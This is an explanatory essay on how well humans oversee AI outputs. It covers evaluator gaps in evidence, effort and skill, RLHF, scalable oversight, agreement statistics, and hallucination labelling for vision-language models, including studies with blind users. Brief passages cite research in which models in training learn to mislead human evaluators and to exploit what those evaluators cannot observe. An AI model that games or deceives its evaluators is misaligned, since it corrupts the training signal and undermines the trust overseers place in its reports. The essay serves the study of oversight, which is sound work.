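# Human oversight of AI models with and without access to the evidence the model used

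## What an evaluator can and cannot check

Human oversight of an AI model consists largely of people judging its outputs. An evaluator reads an answer, a summary or a description of an image and decides whether it is correct, or which of two versions is better. A second AI model can also act as the evaluator. Developers use these judgments to test and train models. How reliable a judgment is depends a good deal on whether the evaluator can see the material the model used.

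Suppose a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text, describes a street photograph and writes that the cyclist is wearing a red helmet. An evaluator who has the same photograph can see that the helmet is blue and mark the claim wrong. Now suppose a model reads an engineering firm's inspection report on a bridge and writes that, according to the report, two bearings on the north side cracked last winter. An evaluator who has never seen the report can check whether bearings tend to crack in winter, whether the claim fits the rest of the answer, and whether the model repeats it when asked again. They can also search for news about the bridge. These checks help the evaluator judge how plausible the claim is, but a model that has misread the report can still make a plausible claim.

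The photograph is a shared input, since the model and the evaluator can both inspect it. With the report there is an information gap: the model has evidence that the evaluator does not have. Only a look at the report would show whether it supports the claim. (Even that would leave open whether the bearings really cracked, because the inspectors may have made a mistake.)

### From a judgment to a training signal

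Developers usually ask evaluators to compare answers, and seldom to write them, because telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one (Lambert, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The evaluator sees a prompt and two answers and marks a preference, often on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Some early projects used an eight-point scale, which rules out ties. Training then usually uses only the winner, not the strength of the preference. Most evaluators for the best-known models are paid professionals. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human comparison at a dollar or more, and that of a comparison by an AI model at less than a cent. Developers now use both kinds extensively.

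Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these comparisons into training. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks the procedure into four steps:

1. Evaluators rank several outputs of the model by some criterion, such as helpfulness.
2. Where more than one person ranked the same output, developers combine the rankings, for instance by majority.
3. Developers use the rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that gives any output a score.
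4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the original model so that it produces high-scoring outputs more often.

The reward model learns the evaluators' habits and applies them when it scores the many outputs that no person reads. If evaluators tend to prefer long or confident answers, its scores will tend to favour such answers too.

Lambert also warns that the "chosen" answer in such data is only the better of those offered and is often not correct. If two summaries of the bridge report both get the bearings wrong, an evaluator will still pick one, and the data will record it as chosen. The record looks the same whether the evaluator consulted the report or went by tone. For some tasks, developers can avoid this problem with an automatic check, such as comparing the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution. Lambert describes training on such verifiable rewards as the fastest-moving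 part of the field, but a summary of a report has no check that simple.

### Three gaps

If the evaluator is now sent the inspection report, the information gap closes. But the report is 140 pages long and the evaluator has ten minutes, so they may never open the page that contradicts the model. This is an effort gap, where the evaluator has the evidence but lacks the time or attention to examine it. With a whole afternoon, they reach the finding on page 93, which is a table of displacement readings. A person with no training in structural engineering can study that table for an hour and still not know whether a bearing has cracked. This is a skill gap, where the evaluator examines the evidence but lacks the knowledge or perception to judge it.

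In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) make nearly the same distinctions. They list mistakes that come from limited time, attention or care; "partial observability", where evaluators do not see everything that matters and a model in training can learn to exploit what they miss; and tasks that people judge badly even with perfect information and extended time. They consider only the last a fundamental limit of RLHF, and class the other two as problems that better methods could reduce.

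These gaps can overlap. Casper and colleagues note that a shortage of time can amount to partial observability. An evaluator who has time to open only six pages of a 140-page report effectively has only those six pages as evidence. The gaps are still worth distinguishing because they have different remedies. For example, sending the document does not help an evaluator who already has it but cannot read the table.

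One way to do the bookkeeping is to write the chance of catching an error as a product:

```
chance of catching an error = chance of having the evidence
                            × chance of examining the relevant part
                            × chance of recognising the error
```

Each chance assumes that the step before it succeeded, so "examining" means examining by someone who has the evidence, and "recognising" means recognising by someone who is looking at the right part. Take an evaluator who has the report, has an even chance of reaching the right page in the time allowed, and would notice the contradiction nine times out of ten once there. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is instructive:

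```
1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
```

Without the report, the first factor was 0, so the evaluator had no chance of catching the error. Sharing the report raises that chance to 45%, but more than half of such errors still get through because sharing changes only the first factor. More time might raise the middle factor to 0.8 and the product to 0.72. For an evaluator who can understand the table only one time in five, the product is 0.10 with the same report and the same ten minutes. The helmet example seems easy because all three factors are close to 1: the evaluator has the photograph, can see the relevant part at a glance, and needs only ordinary colour vision to tell red from blue.

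The product counts only errors that the evaluator catches by consulting the evidence. People also reject some claims they cannot check, including some true ones, because something sounds wrong. The factors are also not independent. An engineer knows which chapter to open, so skill raises both the chance of examining the right page and the chance of understanding it. A model that cites page 93 saves the evaluator the search, if the citation is right.

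### Scalable oversight and sandwiching

Much of the research on these problems is called scalable oversight. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined the problem as how to use limited human oversight effectively in training AI models, which fits an effort gap. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, define it as supervising systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires, which fits a skill gap. Neither definition mentions evidence that the model has and the supervisor lacks, although Bowman and colleagues also worry about models with important knowledge that people lack. *Comprehension Audits* reports that, as of October 2026, no leading AI laboratory had been documented using a scalable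 oversight protocol in production, so nearly everything known about these methods comes from experiments.

In such experiments, someone must be able to judge the model's work to tell whether the supervision succeeded. Sandwiching therefore uses a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts supervise the model as best they can, without help from the experts or access to anything the experts have written. The experts only score the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues give a medical example in which people with no clinical training, who cannot ask a clinician or consult the medical literature, try to get a language model to give only appropriate medical advice.

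The paper's own experiment was more limited. It used questions with known answers instead of experts, and participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it. In one task, participants lacked the knowledge to answer questions from specialised exams (a skill gap). In the other, they had too little time to read the long stories they were asked about (an effort gap). On both tasks, people with an unreliable assistant did better than either the assistant or people alone.

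### Measuring how well evaluators judge

When the right answers are known, the most useful number for oversight is the false positive rate. "Positive" here means that the evaluator accepts the output:

```
false positive rate = wrong outputs the evaluator accepts ÷ all wrong outputs
```

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and an evaluator accepts all 80 correct answers and 8 of the wrong ones. The evaluator judges 92 of the 100 answers correctly, but the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 8 ÷ 20, or 40%. Overall accuracy is high because most of the answers were correct, and an evaluator who accepted everything unread would still score 80%. An evaluator who rejected everything would have a false positive rate of zero, so the rate needs to be reported with the share of correct answers rejected. In the bridge example, if the evaluator accepts every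 error they fail to catch, the false positive rate is one minus the product, or 55%.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) use the measure in this sense in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Their evaluators gave a confidence of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100% that a model's output was correct. Anything above 50% counted as acceptance, so a rating of exactly 50% counted as rejection. To compare a model before and after training, they computed the rate on the same questions for both versions, using only those that both had got wrong.

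Often nobody knows the right answers. Coyne describes two common ways to validate evaluators' work: compare it with "gold" labels that the developers supply, or measure how far the evaluators agree with one another. Measuring agreement takes less work because it needs no gold labels. The best-known measure for two evaluators is Cohen's kappa.

Kappa corrects for luck. Suppose two evaluators each read the same 100 sentences and flag the ones they think are false. Each flags 10, and they reach the same verdict on 90 sentences. The counts have to look like this:

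| | B flags | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags** | 5 | 5 |
| **A accepts** | 5 | 85 |

Ninety per cent agreement looks strong, but two people who each flagged 10 sentences at random would agree often as well. Cohen's method, as *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* sets it out, keeps each person's totals and imagines that they made the assignments by guessing. Both would flag a given sentence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and both would accept it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.82. Kappa then takes the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

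```
kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)
      = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82)
      ≈ 0.44
```

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Its value depends on how chance agreement is defined. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* lists several definitions. In the simplest, each person tosses a fair coin, so chance agreement is 0.5 and an observed agreement of 90% gives a kappa of 0.80. A kappa is hard to interpret if either the definition of chance or the raw counts are missing.

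High agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. Suppose our two evaluators flag the same 10 sentences, so kappa is 1. If those sentences are true but oddly phrased, and the false ones are all among the 90 smooth sentences that both accepted, then each evaluator has accepted every false sentence, a false positive rate of 100%. This can easily happen when neither evaluator can see the source, because both then judge by plausibility, and the same sentences tend to seem plausible to both. Casper and colleagues note more generally that evaluators' mistakes can be correlated. Low agreement can mislead too. If one evaluator can read the engineering table and the other cannot, they will disagree, and one of them may be right every time.

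### The QuALITY dataset

To study this, researchers need questions with known answers and evidence that they can provide in full, limit or withhold. Many have used QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset that Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built to test language models on long texts. It has 6,737 questions, each with four options, on 381 texts of about 1,500 to 6,000 words. Most of the texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, largely science fiction, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. Bowman and colleagues describe a typical text as a story of about 5,000 words that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

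The questions are meant to be hard to answer by skimming. Writers had to read the whole text before writing questions, and they earned a bonus for questions that were answerable but hard to answer in a hurry. To identify these, Pang and colleagues showed each question to five people, gave them 40 seconds to skim the text or search it for keywords, and then gave them 5 seconds to answer. The "hard" subset consists of the questions that most of the five got wrong, which make up about half of the final dataset. Other people read the text with no time limit, and Pang and colleagues kept a question only if a majority of the labels agreed on one answer and most readers found the question clear.

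Without a time limit, the majority vote of three new readers matched the official answer on 93.5% of a sample of 367 questions, and on 89.1% of the hard subset. So there is little skill gap for a careful adult reader. Experimenters can still create an information gap by withholding the story, or an effort gap by supplying it with a short time limit. Bowman and colleagues allowed five minutes, while Wen and colleagues allowed three and cut the options from four to two.

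Every result on QuALITY depends on official answers that were set by majority vote. Many of the questions ask for interpretation, such as how a character feels about something. For those, a "correct" answer is one that agrees with most of the people who read the whole story without a time limit, and so had both the evidence and the time to use it.

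## Checking a description against an image both sides can see

An evaluator can look over most photographs in seconds and look again at any time, while reading one of the QuALITY stories takes 15 to 30 minutes. Checking claims against shared evidence should therefore be easiest with photographs, and many claims about them are easy to check. Even so, people who label errors in image descriptions disagree quite often, and some of their disagreements are not about what they can see.

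### Checking one description

Suppose a photograph shows a woman at a market stall. Three crates of apples stand on the table, she is lifting a fourth, and there is a brown canvas bag on the ground underneath. A vision-language model writes:

> A woman stands behind a market stall with five crates of apples. A dog is lying under the table. She is packing up at the end of the day.

The evaluator splits the description into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. For each claim, they find the relevant part of the photograph, compare the two, and mark any words that are wrong.

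| Claim | Where to look | What is there | Words to mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman stands behind a market stall | Centre | A woman behind a stall | None |
| The crates hold apples | Table and her hands | Apples | None |
| There are five crates | Table and her hands | Four crates | "five" |
| A dog is lying under the table | Under the table | A canvas bag | "dog" |
| She is packing up at the end of the day | Whole picture | A woman lifting a crate in daylight | Perhaps "packing up at the end of the day" |

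Published instructions follow much the same steps. In *Contextualized Evaluation of Vision Language Models through Dynamic, Multi-turn Interactions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told evaluators to go through every sentence and check objects and their number, attributes, relations, and any visible text. These evaluators also had reference captions and a list of object locations. In the labelling task for *ZINA* (Wada, Matsuda and colleagues, 2025), evaluators click on the faulty word and choose one of six error types. If a caption puts an apple "on the table" and the apple is somewhere else, they click "on".

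People who check a description must also decide how much of an error to mark. In *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) asked for the fewest characters that someone would have to edit or delete to make the answer correct. If the answer is "A dog is lying under the table" and the image shows a bag there, they would mark only "dog".

The procedure checks only the statements in the description. If a model wrote only "There is a stall", there would be no errors to mark, however much the model left out.

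### Types of error

Many schemes for classifying errors in image descriptions start from three types, which *Hal-Eval* (Jiang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) defines. In an object error, the description names something that is not in the image or misnames something that is. In an attribute error, it gives an object in the image the wrong colour, size or other property. In a relation error, it misstates how objects in the image are connected, such as by putting a man on a bicycle when he is standing next to it. Jiang and colleagues add a fourth type, the event error, in which the model invents an object and a small story around it, such as a kangaroo foraging beside some zebras. When they had GPT-4 sort the errors in descriptions of 5,000 images, event errors made up a larger share in longer descriptions.

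Other schemes have separate labels for wrong counts and misread signs. Mickus and colleagues use "invention" for things that are not in the image and "mischaracterization" for things that are there but wrongly described, along with misreading, miscounting and a rarely used "other". The first two can be hard to tell apart. One evaluator may call the dog under the table an invention and another may call it a mischaracterization of a bag, although both have caught the error. Mickus and colleagues found that confusion between these two labels was one of the main ways evaluators differed from the label given by a sample's writer or an AI judge.

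The most common type of error depends on how researchers prompted the model. Of the errors that people marked in Li and colleagues' study, 62% involved objects, 20% attributes and 15% relations. But their test included questions about things that were not in the picture, such as the colour of a cat when there was no cat, and object errors were particularly common on those questions. Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) asked for ordinary descriptions in *HalDec-Bench*, and attribute errors were the most common type for many of the models they tested.

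### How accurate the labels are

Gunjal, Yin and Bas (2024) describe an early dataset of this kind, M-HalDetect from 2023, in *Detecting and Preventing Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*. They had InstructBLIP, a vision-language model, describe each of 4,000 everyday photographs four times. Ten people then labelled passages in the 16,000 descriptions as accurate, inaccurate or "analysis", meaning interpretation that the image does not directly show. The labellers could also choose "unsure" as a last resort.

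To qualify, evaluators had to pass a training course with at least 85% accuracy on example tasks, so a person could pass while getting about one example in seven wrong. This threshold did not measure the accuracy of the finished labels. The instructions also let evaluators leave a few words unmarked when a sentence had many segments. Unmarked words counted as accurate, so an error that an evaluator overlooked went into the dataset as a correct statement.

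HalDec-Bench is larger, and Saito and colleagues checked it more closely. It has about 104,300 sentences labelled correct or incorrect, of which 16,800 are incorrect. The researchers first gave evaluators a trial on 100 images and gave further work only to those who met their standard. They inspected the labels in batches of about 200 images and sent poor batches back. Several evaluators then voted on each label, and the votes of trusted evaluators counted for more. If one trusted evaluator or any two evaluators called a sentence incorrect, the researchers reviewed it themselves, because they considered errors harder to label reliably than correct statements.

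As a final check, they drew 100 images with 539 labelled sentences and judged 97% of the labels to be right. This is a good result, though less decisive than it sounds. Since most sentences in the dataset are correct, a person who called everything correct would already be right 84% of the time. And 97% still leaves about 16 wrong labels, which could matter a lot or hardly at all depending on which way they went. If the sample had the same mix as the whole dataset, about 87 of its sentences carried the label "incorrect". Suppose all 16 mistakes were hallucinations that had passed as correct:

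```
false positive rate = 16 ÷ (87 + 16) ≈ 16%
```

If all 16 were false alarms, the rate would be zero. The people doing the final check had also settled the ambiguous cases earlier, so the 97% partly measures how often the labels match their own standard.

Getting labels this good took a trial, repeated inspection, voting and adjudication. One person reading a description once will presumably do worse. Errors are also getting rarer. Saito and colleagues found them in 26.6% of sentences from ShareGPT, a captioning model from 2023, but in 6.5% of those from GPT-5. An evaluator checking GPT-5 would read about 15 sentences to find one with an error.

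### How far evaluators agree

Mickus and colleagues measured agreement on 20,000 answers to questions about images, in Chinese, English, French and Italian. Three annotators labelled each answer independently. Most annotators were university students, and each labelled about 1,250 answers over a month. The researchers drew some answers at random from the output of five vision-language models. They had one of those models, Gemma 3, preselect others from the full output that seemed likely to contain a range of errors. They also had people produce 1,600 answers with deliberate mistakes in the style of a language model. People wrote 400 of these from scratch, and the other 1,200 were translations that people corrected.

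Their score for whether an answer contains any error works like a version of kappa that sets chance agreement at 50%. The share of cases in which two evaluators gave the same verdict is therefore half the score plus one half.

| Source of the answers | Agreement that an error is present | Same verdict | Agreement on the type of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random model output | 0.41 | 70.5% | 0.43 |
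| Model output preselected by an AI judge | 0.46 | 73% | 0.50 |
| Written by people | 0.57 | 78.5% | 0.63 |

The figures for type cannot be compared with the figures for presence, because they cover only answers in which all the evaluators saw an error and are calculated with a different definition of chance. But both sets of figures rise in the same order.

So on random output, two people with the same image, text and instructions disagreed about 30% of the time on whether anything was wrong. The images and questions were deliberately awkward, with three-legged cats and false premises, and agreement on ordinary photographs may well be higher. Agreement also varied by language and model. Excluding human-written answers, the presence score was 0.32 for French and 0.50 for Chinese, and it ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 depending on the model that produced the text.

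I don't think the higher agreement on human-written answers shows that the evaluators had improved. The writers had instructions to include one type of mistake per answer and to make it discoverable from the image alone. Actual model output may mix several types of mistakes or contain ones that the image doesn't reveal, so a test built from planted errors is likely to overstate how well people agree on it. Even with planted errors, evaluators sometimes marked nothing where the writer had intended a mistake.

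SHROOM-Visions, a 2026 competition in detecting such errors automatically, uses the same labelled data. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* (Ehsan, Penttilä and colleagues, 2026), a paper by one of the entrants, reports a figure that looks far worse: 80 to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated were marked by only one of the three evaluators.

This sounds like near-total disagreement, but the unit matters. Suppose three evaluators all notice that there is no dog under the table. Two mark "dog", and the third marks "A dog is lying under the table". The longer passage has 30 characters, and 27 of them have only one evaluator's mark:

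```
27 ÷ 30 = 90%
```

All three agree about the dog, yet the figure is worse than the one for the competition data because long passages marked by only one person weigh heavily in any count of characters. Mickus and colleagues also measured the overlap between two evaluators by dividing the number of characters both marked by the number either marked. For the preselected answers, the overlap averaged 0.42, or 0.31 when characters counted as shared only if both evaluators chose the same error type. In the dog example, the overlap between the short mark and the long one is only 0.1.

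Boundaries don't explain all of the disagreement, since the scores for presence ignore them and are still modest. For an experiment on oversight, it seems safer to ask whether an evaluator caught an error than whether they marked exactly the same words as someone else. This is partly why Saito and colleagues focused on whole sentences.

### Which claims people dispute

Mickus and colleagues break their agreement scores down by source, model and language, but not by type of error. Most of the evidence about which claims are hard to agree on comes from the labelling rules and from the disputes that researchers describe.

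Claims that an object is present are probably the easiest to check. An evaluator checking for a dog, for example, has one place to look and one thing to look for. Tiny or blurred objects are harder to check, and Saito and colleagues had an "unknown" label for objects too small to recognise.

Counts take more care because the evaluator has to find every item and decide what qualifies. Someone who looks only at the table will count three crates and miss the one in the woman's hands. Vague quantities are worse. The guidelines from Mickus and colleagues give "three people" as an error when only two are visible, which is easy to apply. Their instructions to the AI judge add that "many people" is wrong if there are only two. With nine people in the picture, I doubt that everyone would agree. (Saito and colleagues found that AI detectors are weak on counts and on the direction objects face, but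 that is a result about models.)

Spatial relations often depend on point of view. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* that both people and models mistake a hand on the right side of the frame for the person's right hand, when it is the left. Two evaluators who see the hand clearly can still disagree about whether it is the "right hand" if one judges from the viewer's side and the other from the person's. A sharper image can't settle that disagreement, but a written rule about which point of view to use can.

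Inferences cause the most basic disagreement, because researchers themselves treat them differently. For example, the photograph fits the claim "She is packing up at the end of the day", but it would fit equally well if she were setting up in the morning.

- Under the rules of Gunjal and colleagues, this is "analysis", and it becomes inaccurate only if it is implausible.
- Mickus and colleagues would have evaluators mark it as a hallucination, because it states a fact that no one can verify from the image.
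- For Saito and colleagues it would probably be "unknown", and they leave such sentences out of the evaluation.

The same sentence could thus count as neutral, wrong or not at all.

Evaluators can disagree about what an image supports even when they follow the same scheme. Mickus and colleagues allow "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but not "This is a beach in Thailand" for a generic tropical beach. An evaluator who recognises a less famous building will accept a location that another evaluator marks as unsupported. Ehsan and colleagues found that people had marked some correct locations in the data as hallucinations because the place name didn't appear in the image. Hedging doesn't remove the problem, because the guidelines tell evaluators to disregard "seems" in a sentence like "She seems to be packing up" and judge the claim itself.

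Two people can look at an image to settle whether it shows a dog, but looking for longer won't help them if they apply different standards for how much a description may infer. I think this is the main qualification to the idea that a shared image makes oversight easy.

### Training on the labels

Two early projects used human checks against the image to train models in different ways. In LLaVA-RLHF, from 2023, evaluators picked the less hallucinated of two answers, and the reward model received captions and other facts about the image to help it score new answers. In RLHF-V, people corrected the model's descriptions by hand, so the training data showed which words were wrong as well as which description was better.

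The LLaVA-RLHF project also produced MMHal, a test in which GPT-4 grades the severity of hallucination from 0 to 6. How much an improvement on such a test means depends on how accurate the grader is. When Li and colleagues applied this grader to their own conversations, its scores correlated with the number of errors people found at between −0.02 and 0.33, depending on the model.

Gunjal and colleagues used M-HalDetect in two ways and had people measure the results. In one, they trained a reward model to check each sentence of a description against the image. They then generated 16 or 64 descriptions with InstructBLIP and kept the one the reward model scored best. This leaves InstructBLIP unchanged but makes every answer slower and more expensive.

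The other way was to train InstructBLIP directly on the marked passages, with a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from preferences without a separate reward model. For each passage, it compares the model in training with the original:

```
r = log(probability under the model in training
        ÷ probability under the original model)

loss = −log σ(βr)     for a passage marked accurate
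loss = −log σ(−βr)    for a passage marked inaccurate
```

Here σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which they set to 0.5, controls how strongly the change in probability affects the loss. Training lowers the loss. At the start the two models are identical, so r is 0 and the loss is 0.69. If the model in training becomes half as likely to write the inaccurate passage with the dog, r falls to −0.69 and the loss for that passage drops to 0.53. For an accurate passage, the loss drops when the model becomes more likely to write it.

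To measure the effect, people labelled descriptions of 50 new images. The table gives the share of words that were inaccurate, leaving out analysis.

| Model and method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP, trained on the marked passages | 29% | 17% |
| InstructBLIP, best of 16 descriptions | 29% | 18% |
| InstructBLIP, best of 64 descriptions | 29% | 13% |
| LLaVA, best of 16 descriptions | 19.5% | 16.6% |
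| mPLUG-OWL, best of 16 descriptions | 52.4% | 29.3% |

The results for LLaVA and mPLUG-OWL are encouraging because the reward model had learned only from errors in InstructBLIP's descriptions. (For mPLUG-OWL, the paper's abstract gives a reduction of 57%, but these figures work out at 44%.)

The results call for some caution because the people who measured them followed the same labelling instructions as those who supplied the training data, so both groups could have missed the same kinds of error. Gunjal and colleagues also saw signs that the trained model's descriptions had become slightly more generic. Vaguer descriptions contain fewer claims that can be wrong, and the rate of inaccurate words doesn't penalise vagueness.

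The treatment of inferences also affected the results. The 17% figure comes from training that ignored passages marked as analysis. When the researchers treated analysis as an error, the inaccurate share stayed at 30%. They suspect this was because InstructBLIP often ended a description with a sentence of interpretation, and training it to avoid that sentence may have made it keep writing after it had nothing accurate left to add. A reward model with only two labels, accurate and inaccurate, instead gave analysis very high scores, so it favoured descriptions with more interpretation and fewer checkable facts.

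Improvements on single descriptions may also fail to carry over to conversation. In tests by Li and colleagues, an AI examiner asks a series of questions about an image, some with false premises. People found errors in 18.3% of the sentences LLaVA-1.5 wrote as captions and in 38.3% of those it wrote in conversation. The researchers then compared four methods for reducing hallucination with the original models. Only RLAIF-V, which trains on feedback from AI models, consistently reduced it. The other three did about as well as the original models or worse.

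Human labels can also help clean training data. Developers can use HalDec-Bench to test AI detectors before using them to filter captions that other models will learn from. In one trial, Saito and colleagues had Llama-4 score captions by GPT-4o and kept the highest-scoring fifth of the sentences. The share with errors fell from about 8% to 5%, which is useful, but most of the discarded four-fifths were correct.

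The most elaborate recent scheme is CHAI (Critique-based Human-AI Oversight), which Cen and colleagues developed for video. Video is harder to check than a photograph because even a five-second clip can show several people entering and leaving while the camera moves. Checking it also takes more knowledge, since untrained people often confuse a zoom with a camera that physically moves forward, and replaying the clip won't teach them the difference. Cen and colleagues therefore spent a year defining about 200 visual terms with more than 100 professional video creators, and trained their evaluators to use them.

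The work on each video then goes as follows:

1. An expert labels features that are easy to miss, such as camera shake or a shift in focus.
2. A model drafts a description from these labels.
3. The expert checks the draft against the video and writes a critique of what is wrong or missing and how to fix it.
4. The model revises the draft.
5. If errors remain, the expert improves the critique and the model tries again.

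The finished descriptions are 200 to 400 words long. Cen and colleagues report that this method was more efficient than having people edit captions by hand and produced more accurate descriptions. They suggest that the experts could focus on checking because the model did the writing.

Each video yields a draft, a critique and a revision, and all three can go into training. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-VL, on about 4,000 videos, and it outperformed Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro on their benchmark. Adding the critiques also gave better results than training with standard DPO or the RLHF-V method. These gains are in the quality of video descriptions and can't be converted into a drop in the share of wrong words, which is what Gunjal and colleagues measured.

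The gains depended heavily on the quality of the critiques. When Cen and colleagues varied it, training worked better with critiques that were correct, complete and specific about how to fix the description. For the market photograph, a good critique would say that there are four crates, that the supposed dog is a canvas bag, and that the photograph doesn't show whether the woman is packing up or setting up. If the expert misses the mistake about the dog, the revision will probably keep it. Training will then treat a description with an imaginary dog as the preferred version, even though the expert had the photograph.

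## Judging image descriptions without seeing the image

Blind and low-vision people often can't check an image description by looking at the picture again, as a sighted expert could, yet many use vision-language models every day to read labels, choose clothes or find out what is in a room. In *It's trained by non-disabled people*, Garg, Tang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who use such tools. Of these, 66 used them at least weekly to identify products, and more than half rarely or never checked the answers with a sighted person.

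These users judge much the same kind of output as sighted people who label image descriptions, but only the sighted evaluators can see the image the model used. Comparing the two groups gives a fairly direct idea of what seeing the image contributes to their judgments, although the groups differ in other ways too.

### The same answers with and without the image

*Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Xu et al., 2024) introduced VizWiz-LF, a dataset of 4,200 answers to questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. The 600 image-question pairs came from the VizWiz collection, with 150 each about identifying an object, describing it, reading text and other matters. Twenty people with experience describing images for blind people wrote one detailed answer per question, spending about four minutes on each answer. Six vision-language models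 answered the same questions.

Many of the photographs are blurred or badly framed, or don't show the thing in question. Sighted crowdworkers had marked 230 of the 600 questions as unanswerable. In one, the user asks for the expiration date on a package of non-dairy cheese, but the photograph is too blurry to read. The human expert wrote that the date was not visible, and GPT-4V asked for a clearer picture. Gemini answered "06 05 2023", which looks like a good answer to anyone who can't see the photograph and tell that the date did not come from it.

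Twenty blind or low-vision people and 20 sighted people then judged answers from the experts, GPT-4V and Gemini. Only some of the sighted evaluators had the image. Some of the blind or low-vision evaluators had a crowdworker's short description of the image, and the others had only the question and answers. Everyone ranked three answers to each of 12 questions, then rated 36 answers on a three-point scale for relevance, helpfulness, fluency and plausibility, meaning how likely the answer was to be correct. The sighted evaluators with the image rated correctness instead of plausibility.

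All the groups ranked the expert and GPT-4V answers above Gemini's, but they differed on whether Gemini's answers were right. Sighted evaluators with the image rated Gemini's answers significantly lower than the others for correctness and helpfulness, saying Gemini's contained false information. Blind evaluators found the answers from all three sources plausible, with an average rating of 0.84 out of 1.

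In interviews, the blind evaluators said that detail made an answer seem more correct and expressions of doubt made it seem less correct. The experts and GPT-4V often expressed doubt because the photographs were poor. Gemini expressed doubt less often, and the evaluators trusted its answers even though they were short. An answer that accurately warned about a bad photograph could therefore seem less correct than one that guessed confidently.

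Some of the difference in ratings comes from the different questions, since a person can reasonably call an answer plausible and then find on checking that it is false. The ratings also average over answerable and unanswerable questions, so they don't give a false positive rate for invented dates. But they suggest that blind evaluators had little chance of noticing where Gemini was worse. The models' record on unanswerable questions shows the extent of what evaluators could miss. The table gives the share of the 230 unanswerable questions on which an answer included a statement that the question could not be answered.

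| Source | Default | With an instruction to decline when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 57% | – |
| GPT-4V | 82% | 88% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 42% | 84% |
| BLIP-2 | 16% | 73% |
| Gemini | 14% | 51% |
| LLaVA | 14% | 74% |
| InstructBLIP | 10% | 72% |

(Elsewhere the paper gives 59% for GPT-4V's default.) By default, four of the six models nearly always answered as if the photograph contained what the user needed. The instruction helped, but 30% to 47% of the models' refusals were then on questions that the crowdworkers had considered answerable.

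The labels are open to dispute. The experts, who had the same photographs as the crowdworkers, answered 99 of the 230 questions labeled "unanswerable" and declined 61 of the other 370. Some of those 99 answers may seem like failures to decline only because the experts could make out more than the crowdworkers did.

### Spotting errors with the object in hand

A blind person who asks about a can of soup is usually holding the can. *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (Hong and Kacorri, 2024) measured how much this helps. Of the 12 participants, three were totally blind, five had some light perception and four were legally blind, which can include some useful sight. At home, each participant photographed 15 packaged foods and drinks with a phone app, which answered with one of 15 product names or "Don't know". After a "Don't know", they took another picture. Once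 the app gave a name, they said whether they thought it was right and how sure they were. They went through all the products twice.

The app was an image classifier, not a vision-language model, and it was right about 76% of the time. The average results per person were:

| | Participant accepted the name | Participant rejected it |
|---|---|---|
| Name was right | 21.83 | 0.83 |
| Name was wrong | 3.67 | 3.17 |

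```
false positive rate = 3.67 ÷ (3.67 + 3.17) ≈ 54%
right names rejected = 0.83 ÷ (21.83 + 0.83) ≈ 4%
```

Hong and Kacorri instead average each person's rate of catching errors, which gives 49%. By either method, participants accepted about half the wrong names while rejecting very few right ones.

Participants seldom suspected that they were missing so many errors. They were certain or very certain in 84% of the trials where they accepted a wrong name and 90% of those where they accepted a right one, so their confidence did little to distinguish the two. Afterwards, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors had been hard to identify, perhaps because they judged the difficulty by the errors they noticed. One participant easily caught a confusion between chicken broth and diced tomatoes because broth is more liquid. A person who accepts "Coca-Cola" for a can of Diet Coke gets no such clue and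 has no reason to remember the trial as difficult.

Practice did not help participants catch more errors either. They caught 51% in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant, although they decided faster in the second round.

The same problem affects what people report about apps they already use. Interviews with the participants covered 20 person-app pairs. In six, the person reported never encountering a recognition error, and in nine, the person never verified the output. One participant said, "If it's wrong, I wouldn't know."

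The person can feel the can's shape, which the camera also captures, but only the camera captures the printed flavour. In the product from the first section, the person's chance of having the evidence is therefore close to 1 for "This is a can" and close to 0 for "This is the apricot one".

### Substitutes for sight

For *Misfitting With AI*, Alharbi, Lor and colleagues (2024) interviewed 26 people, 25 of them totally blind, about how they verify the output of AI tools. Many used touch or sound. An app identified one person's item as possibly an ice pop, but the person could feel that it was a pack of corn on the cob. Another person knew from the material that a shirt was the lavender one, although the app identified it as light blue.

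Context can also expose a mistake, especially in text. Several interviewees automatically corrected misread letters, such as "dot corn" for "dot com" in a web address. But this works only when the error produces something odd. When an app interpreted "10/01" on a work document as a deadline of October 1st instead of January 10th, the wrong date was just as plausible as the right one.

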